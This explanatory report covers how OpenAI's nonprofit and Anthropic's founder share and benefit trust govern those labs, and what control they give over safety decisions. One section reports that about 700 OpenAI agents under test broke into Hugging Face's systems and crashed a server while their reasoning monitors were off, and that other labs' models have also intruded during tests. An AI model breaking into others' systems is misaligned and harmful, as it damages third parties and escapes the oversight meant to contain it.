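OpenAI's nonprofit has legally controlled its for-profit arm since 2019, but as far as the public knows, it has rarely used that control against the company's financial interests. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. Its safety committee has since delayed two models, on dates OpenAI has not disclosed. In 2024 the board proposed giving up control, and it dropped the plan only after two state attorneys general intervened.

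### The 2019 structure

By 2019 OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. OpenAI (2024) describes its solution as a "bespoke structure", a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled and whose investors accepted a limit on their returns.

The nonprofit's directors managed the for-profit, so they could overrule or replace its executives without asking investors. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the structure reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

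This arrangement gave the directors strong formal powers. They could stop a product they thought was dangerous, and investors would have had little ground to complain because they had agreed that the mission came before profit. But the directors couldn't force investors to keep investing or employees to stay.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In a short public statement that gave no examples, the board alleged that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job.

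The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, summarises a New Yorker article reporting that Sutskever had collected seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Greg Brockman shouldn't run OpenAI. He sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. After the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman on a call to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this but doesn't deny it. Toner has since said that one thing that troubled the board was learning from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

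Microsoft, which had almost no warning of the dismissal, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and was ready to hire their colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

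The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the old board had fired Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the firm worked for directors who had joined as part of the deal for Altman's return. Its conclusions therefore deserve some caution, though its criticism of the old board's haste is easy to believe.

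One reading of these events is that nonprofit control failed. The board had all the legal power, but it gave way because the employees and Microsoft could take the company's value elsewhere. If it couldn't remove an executive it distrusted, it would probably also have struggled to stop a product worth billions of dollars.

On the other reading, the board had enough power and used it badly. It fired Altman, a popular leader, without telling employees what he had done, and it had no successor who could hold the staff together. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had shown them evidence that he had hidden a dangerous model.

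Both readings are partly right, but the first is more worrying. Better preparation would have improved the board's chances, but the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given employees reason to side with Altman. Directors are also likely to make mistakes in a crisis, so a safeguard that works only when they handle everything well is weak.

### The plan to give up control

Thirteen months later, OpenAI's board published a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

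OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had ever imagined, and that investors supplying such sums wanted ordinary shares. Investors couldn't vote on how OpenAI was run, but some had already made this a condition of their funding. According to Mint, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit.

OpenAI also complained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". But OpenAI had designed that structure so that the board would put the mission ahead of those interests.

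Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. He worried that a rich nonprofit doing charitable work on the side would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In April 2025, former employees, legal scholars and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed Not For Private Gain's open letter, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their concern about control was reasonable, because a nonprofit with $30 billion could fund many clinics but could not use the money to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

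Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, before OpenAI published the plan. Under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal.

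On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the decision more directly to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta.

The directors may have believed that a richer charity would do more good than one that controlled a company short of capital. But they had a duty to protect the mission, and they proposed to give up control of the company, which was their main means of protecting it. Public officials, whom OpenAI's investors could not hire or dismiss, preserved that control.

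OpenAI had not yet settled what "control" would mean. A week after the announcement, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit might not even be able to dismiss the PBC's directors. Three days later, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that many of its critics' legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* identifies the central question as whether the people who run the company day to day would still have a legal duty to put the mission above profit.

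### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC). The table, based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows how the new structure differs from the earlier one and from the plan OpenAI abandoned.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
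|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Managed it | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints its directors; can block decisions on safety and security |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

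The agreement left the nonprofit with much more control than the December plan would have, but much less than it had before. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, called it "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been", according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*.

#### The Foundation's stake

After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that fair compensation for what the nonprofit gave up would have left it with more than half the shares.

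Part of OpenAI's answer is the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would take growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI has not published how many shares the Foundation would receive.

*Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. This seems only partly right. The payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation gains nothing from rushing out a product that later ruins the company. It does gain from growth, though, which caution often slows.

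The ordinary shares create the same problem, and probably a larger one. If the safety committee delays a model and the delay cuts OpenAI Group's value by $50 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake loses $13 billion. Its reported 2% stake in the old company would have lost about $1 billion, leaving aside its claim on profits above the cap. The directors can't keep the Foundation's money, so they are less tempted than if they owned the shares. But the body that is supposed to ignore profit in safety decisions now stands to lose far more money from them.

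In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presents it as an advantage that the Foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. The Foundation first committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

#### Class N shares

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, whose holder has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) explains that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

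The terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in return for Bonta's promise not to object. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its business, or create other shares that can vote on directors. These protections stop investors from outvoting the Foundation or diluting its control.

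Investors do have one way to challenge the Foundation's control: they can vote to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it, which would be very hard to achieve. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, about 74% of the other shares would be enough. Shareholders could therefore punish a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

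A more serious weakness is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide to surrender the Foundation's Class N shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. This gives him time to go to court, but not a veto. The protection would be stronger if the memorandum required his consent, especially since this board had been willing to give up control less than a year earlier.

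#### What directors may consider

When deciding safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." The same rule applies to members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", so a lot depends on how OpenAI classifies a decision. Releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon clearly counts, but putting advertisements in ChatGPT presumably doesn't, so the directors could legally weigh the revenue. OpenAI introduced advertisements in February 2026, although Altman had earlier called advertising an undesirable last resort, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Lobbying also seems to fall outside the rule, which Not For Private Gain regrets because a law that makes AI safer might reduce OpenAI's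 profits. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon could be classified either way.

Even when the rule applies, a director can argue that a delay would only help a less careful competitor, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the director was actually worried about revenue.

The new rule also covers fewer people than the old one. The 2019 company's operating agreement required the company itself to put the mission first, whereas the new rule applies only to directors. Engineers and managers make most safety decisions, such as whether to keep running a test after something odd happens, and the directors can apply the rule only to decisions they hear about.

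#### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive everything its directors receive. The committee can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", including how OpenAI trains and tests models before release. OpenAI must give the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety actions, consistent with the company's practice before the restructuring. The details of that practice are in a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, but OpenAI has published neither.

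A less obvious strength of the agreement is the resources it gives the Foundation. OpenAI Group must provide, without charge, whatever staff, models and research the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two boards disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation lacked staff for oversight, it would therefore be largely to blame.

### The first year

There is some evidence that the committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that, besides the two formal delays, the committee had held up models on many other occasions by requesting more data before a final review. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long any delay lasted or what it cost, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee's decisions lost the company a large profit or only delayed a model by a few days.

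The committee seems to have had little help. In late 2025 it had four part-time members and no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours. Three of the four must also have been directors of OpenAI Group, since Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain still found no public sign that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive.

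Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his wording may not mean much, but it is a strange way to describe a body that has the power to stop any model.

#### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. It is also the most informative test so far of the Foundation's oversight, because several of OpenAI's decisions beforehand were plainly about safety and security:

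- On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- OpenAI did not run its usual monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests.
- After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

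Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The incident is weaker evidence of noncompliance than it looks, because the staff may have misjudged the danger without thinking about money, and Anthropic and Meta models have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

The incident is better evidence that oversight did not reach far enough into the company. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which was no use here because the harm came from models OpenAI was still testing. Its authority over development could have helped only if someone had told the committee what was happening, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone did. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

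In August OpenAI slowed some training of GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The slowdown probably cost the company money. But the public doesn't know whether the Foundation insisted on it or management decided alone, so it is weak evidence about whether nonprofit control has held.

#### The boards

The agreement required the Foundation to have one director besides Kolter who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano is a prominent AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, so he is well placed to question its engineers.

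The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published on the agreement's first anniversary, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It suggests that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing is suspicious, but the appointment came seven weeks early, not at the last minute as the report card says. Christiano's expertise is also useful whatever OpenAI's motive was.

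The report card's complaint about the number of shared directors is more convincing. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano and Kolter, the other two, would need four of those nine to form a majority and overrule the company. In a vote on replacing OpenAI Group's board, most of the Foundation's directors would be judging their own performance. California's agreement is meant to address this through annual training on directors' separate duties, which OpenAI Group's compliance officer helps provide.

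*Our structure* said that a second director would "transition" off the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap, but OpenAI brought in a newcomer instead. In July it had also added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, to both boards.

Other directors have business ties. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes, according to the report card. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties weaken the assurance that most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent, particularly since the board itself decides who counts as independent, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision.

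OpenAI says that sharing directors between the Foundation and the company avoids "fragmented governance" and makes the mission and commercial success advance together. The argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it than outsiders would, and two hostile boards could end up in a dispute like the one between Unilever and Ben & Jerry's. But the Foundation's control matters most when safety and revenue conflict, which is also when having the same people on both boards is most awkward.

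#### Has OpenAI kept its commitments?

Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments one by one in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment.

| Verdict | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation holds Class N; the committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
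| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines and board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; independent directors |
| Too early to judge | 2 | The second Foundation-only director; the annual public report |

Christiano's appointment settled one of the last two. The campaign has criticised the restructuring from the start, so its willingness to find OpenAI compliant is fairly good evidence that the formal structure is in place. The three doubtful items concern how OpenAI uses that structure. The campaign saw no sign of a breach on the eight "presumed" items, but it had little means of finding one.

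### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a stock-market listing by July 2026 but has since postponed the listing until 2027. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports that OpenAI raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. At the third-quarter rate, even the full $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses. With losses this large and a listing planned, OpenAI can't easily ignore what investors want.

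Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. The coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses what its structure could cost investors. Bracy and Aguilar point out that people who buy the shares will own part of a company controlled by a charity that must put its mission above the share price.

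Although critics think the Foundation hardly uses this power, their warning to investors about it could produce useful information. OpenAI might have to explain in its prospectus which decisions count as "safety and security", something it hasn't told the public. But if investors took the Foundation's power seriously, they might pay less for the shares, which would give OpenAI a reason to define those decisions narrowly before it sells any.

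Nothing in the California memorandum ends the Foundation's control when OpenAI lists its shares. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contractual powers will survive the listing. If investors asked for weaker Class N rights as a condition of buying shares, the Foundation's board would decide whether to agree, and Bonta's office would have at least 21 days to challenge the decision.

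## How does Anthropic divide control, and how do other labs compare?

No charity controls Anthropic. Its seven co-founders decide most shareholder votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust picks most of the directors. People who bought shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026 can't outvote either group.

### The terms of the listing

Anthropic applied confidentially to sell shares on 1 June 2026 and published its S-1, the registration document for a US share sale, on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results and most of the missing financial figures, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. On 10 November the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share.

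Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) calls the offering the largest initial offering on record. Including employees' share options, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share and around $2 trillion at the opening price. Six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The banks that ran the sale also have an option to buy 147 million more shares, which could raise another $12.2 billion, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

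Anthropic faces pressure from its spending commitments as well as from voting rights. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so it can't hold back products for long without spending its reserves. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the sale, so a board that wanted to delay a model by six months could probably afford to.

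### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Two of them consist of a single share.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One vote per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' holding company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
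| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes, the same as Class A |

The "general vote" covers matters that Anthropic puts to its stockholders as a whole, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose.

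Class N shares reduce the influence of Anthropic's biggest suppliers. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion, but their Class N shares normally have no votes. If they sell the shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become voting Class A shares. Both companies can still put pressure on Anthropic because it depends on their computers.

Founder control through special shares is common, while Anthropic's trust is much more unusual. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

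Anthropic's first draft of its S-1 left control of the company with the trust and included no founder share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares successive drafts. By the end of September, a later draft proposed a founder share with 50.1% of the general vote, which Anthropic would issue immediately before completing the offering. Under this proposal, the trust keeps its directors but no longer has the only special vote in the company.

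### If every public shareholder votes no

Suppose Anthropic's Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, and the founders own none of them. The company proposes a merger that the founders support and every other shareholder opposes.

The Class F share doesn't have a fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1% of the total:

$$F = \frac{0.501}{0.499} \times 10 \text{ billion} \approx 10.04 \text{ billion votes}$$

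The founders win by 10.04 billion votes to 10 billion. If Anthropic then sells another 5 billion Class A shares, the founders' share carries about 15.06 billion votes, and they win again. The actual margin would be wider, because the founders also own Class A shares. If 1.5 billion of the original 10 billion votes were theirs, the public would lose by about 58% to 42%.

The seven members of Founder LLC each have one vote on how to use the Class F share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, therefore need the votes of at least two of the other five: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, isn't a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

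If three founders supported the merger, three opposed it and one abstained, neither side would have a majority. The company would then generally count the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders took part. Everyone else opposes the merger in this example, so it would fail overwhelmingly. Public shareholders therefore decide general votes unless four founders agree.

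Each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still keep a vote in Founder LLC, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists roughly 243 million Class A shares per founder, including some options. If four founders each kept 2% of that, together they would own about 19 million shares, or about 0.1% of the company, and could still direct 50.1% of the general vote.

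This rule has a charitable purpose, since each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and would otherwise lose power by doing so. It also removes one of the usual arguments for founder control, that founders have the most to lose from a bad decision.

### If the trust wants new directors

The trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board. Suppose the board votes 6–1 to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. Three of the trust's directors voted with the majority, so the trustees decide to replace them, but the founders object.

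The founders can't legally stop this with their 50.1%, because only the Class T share counts in electing or removing the trust's directors. If the three replacements and the remaining trust director all want to wait, the board can now vote 4–3 to delay the model. The same four could also dismiss Amodei, which the trust can't do itself.

But the trustees can't tell the new directors how to vote, and those directors still have to balance profit against the mission, as at any PBC. If just one of the four disagreed with the trustees, the release would go ahead.

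The trust would also have to act quickly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four board seats, resigned in May 2026 and had not been replaced by 7 October. His departure left three directors on each side. Under the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust could lose its majority through a single vacancy. A company can release a model in much less time than that seat had been empty. The trust is therefore better suited to changing the company's direction over a year or two than to stopping a particular release.

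The founders and the trust can each block some major changes. A merger, for example, normally needs approval from the board and then from the stockholders. The trust's directors could reject it in the board vote, and the founders could reject it in the stockholder vote.

### The trustees

Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. None of the four was also a director of Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's two boards share members.

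Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic intends them to be "financially disinterested", meaning that a rise in its share price should not make them richer. Self-selection keeps investors out, but the public the trustees are supposed to serve also has no say in choosing them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like a "good governance body, not an AI safety body". The complaint is fair about the current members, who between them know a lot about health, economics, national security and physics. Anthropic's description of the trust, however, puts expertise in AI safety first. In 2023 the trustees included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A good trustee doesn't have to be able to train a model, but trustees without expertise in AI safety depend more on what Anthropic's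 staff tell them.

The company owes the trust some information. Under the pre-listing certificate, it had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This would give the trustees time to act through their directors. But to judge whether those directors were doing a good job, the trustees would need regular access to the safety team's findings, which advance notice of a transfer doesn't provide.

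### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust keeps its power only while the people it is supposed to check allow it.

The ordinary vote doesn't give the founders and employees this power, since Class F has no say over the trust's seats. They would have to change the rules that give the trust those seats. Employees' Class E shares carry votes only on "certain limited matters", which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as "specified protections". Mowshowitz's reading is correct if these matters include the trust's own powers and if the founders' and employees' combined votes are enough to change those powers. The summary of the share classes on the front page of Anthropic's S-1 doesn't settle either point, so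 his claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

Before the listing, the certificate let the company convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and the support of large majorities in several classes. That is strong protection, but the trust also operates under a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the S-1, warned that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

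The founders' new share could greatly affect such a vote. Suppose a change to the trust needs 75% of the general vote and Class F counts towards it. The founders start with 50.1%, so they need only half of the Class A votes to reach 75%. All the other shareholders together can reach only 49.9%. The founders' share would then protect the trust from investors while making it easier for the founders to change it. If the rules exclude Class F, it would have neither effect. Anthropic could make its structure much easier to trust by stating the exact threshold in plain language.

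A related worry is who can enforce the trust agreement. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* discusses a provision that lets the company, and stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough, go to court to enforce it. Someone told the author that this is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules, which the author found reassuring but had not verified.

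Whatever the legal answer is, the founders and employees might be able to overrule the trust in practice, as OpenAI's staff did with their board in 2023. If Anthropic's trust installed directors who dismissed Amodei, and the other founders and most of the researchers threatened to resign, the new board would be in a similar position to OpenAI's. The trust would be more likely to prevail if it had explained its reasons to the staff beforehand.

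### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share has no expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share.

If the fifth founder left on 1 January 2030, leaving two, the 90 days would run until 1 April 2030. The transition would end in late June 2031, almost 18 months after the fifth departure.

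Until then, power becomes more concentrated each time a founder leaves. It takes four of the seven founders to direct the share, but would take only two if three remained. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were two of the last three, they could control the general vote without anyone else's support. The founders could keep the share for decades, because no age or term limit requires them to leave.

After the share ends, Class A holders decide general votes and elect the other three directors. The trust keeps its right to choose a majority of directors as long as the Class T share exists. Its power would probably grow then, because no single bloc would still hold more than half of the votes.

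### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, about a week before it published the S-1, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The fund received 846,840,960 Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. For each 50% rise in the share price, the board can add up to another 2%.

With a starting price of $83, the thresholds and the fund's maximum stake would look like this:

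| Share price | Rise since the last threshold | Fund's stake if the board adds 2% each time |
|---|---|---|
| $83 | | 5% |
| $124.50 | 50% | 7% |
| $186.75 | 50% | 9% |
| About $280 | 50% | 11% |

Anthropic did not disclose the baseline when it announced the fund. More importantly, the top-ups are optional, so the fund could stay at 5% however valuable the company becomes.

Anthropic says money from its public benefit fund could go to nonprofits, to efforts to address AI's effects on workers, or directly to specific groups of people. None of the fund's equity may pay for lobbying or political donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic calculates that about 20% of its shares will serve public purposes through the fund, the founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations. The founders' pledges, which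 make up a large part of this, aren't legally binding.

The fund is a generous commitment by the standards of public companies, but it doesn't change who controls Anthropic. The fund's shares have no votes, and the fund itself is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is a separate charity with legal control of a lab. Elon Musk responded by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". On the first day's numbers, this would have come to roughly $9 per person worldwide at the offer price, so concentrating the money on people who lose their jobs might well do more good. But the fund has a weakness that Musk's suggestion would avoid, since people who owned the shares wouldn't need Anthropic's board to decide whether they deserved help.

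### Arguments for and against the design

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. The trust is meant to supply some of that missing accountability for decisions whose consequences "reach far beyond Anthropic".

The founders' share guards against a different danger, which is that investors who want faster growth could use their votes to elect three directors and support a hostile takeover. Anthropic describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They have worked together since leaving OpenAI in 2020. Control by seven people is also safer than control by one, because a founder who behaves badly has to persuade three others.

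Anthropic announced the trust before OpenAI's 2023 crisis, but the design also lowers the risk of a similar one, because trustees who can only appoint directors are less likely than OpenAI's board was to dismiss a chief executive over a weekend. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was planning the trust, as saying "Stability is a key". Hadfield still thought something similar could happen at Anthropic.

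Critics object that founder control protects founders' bad judgment as well as their good judgment. For example, Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the subject. Shareholders don't always want to put profit before safety, and a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore them even when they are right.

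Fortune (2026) quotes law professor Jesse Fried complaining that the mission directors at Ben & Jerry's "couldn't easily be removed". Anthropic's public investors have less power than Unilever had over Ben & Jerry's, since they can remove neither the trustees nor the founders by an ordinary vote. Anthropic warns investors that its structure could deter a takeover they would like, and that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

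Secrecy is an easier problem to fix. In October, before the S-1 appeared, loops called on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently signed. That second agreement could oblige the trust to appoint particular directors, and outsiders can't tell how independent the trust is without knowing whether it does.

The trust is also hard to judge by its record. Its appointments include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Both are experienced directors whom the founders had no obvious reason to oppose, so appointing them was a weak test of whether the trust would choose someone the founders disliked.

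On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow frontier development on its own. The promise and this interpretation are compatible if Anthropic delays individual models when it finds a problem but otherwise keeps up with its competitors. They would conflict if the problem took years to solve. The founders have enough votes to stop investors from overturning Amodei's promise, but investors also couldn't stop him and three others from abandoning it.

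### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind's founders also wanted a structure that would prevent any single company from controlling powerful AI. They sold the company to Google in 2014 and spent years negotiating for more independence, including a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. By then the founders had little leverage, because Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its research. Anthropic's founders had a much easier task, because they could write the trust into their company's rules while they still controlled the company.

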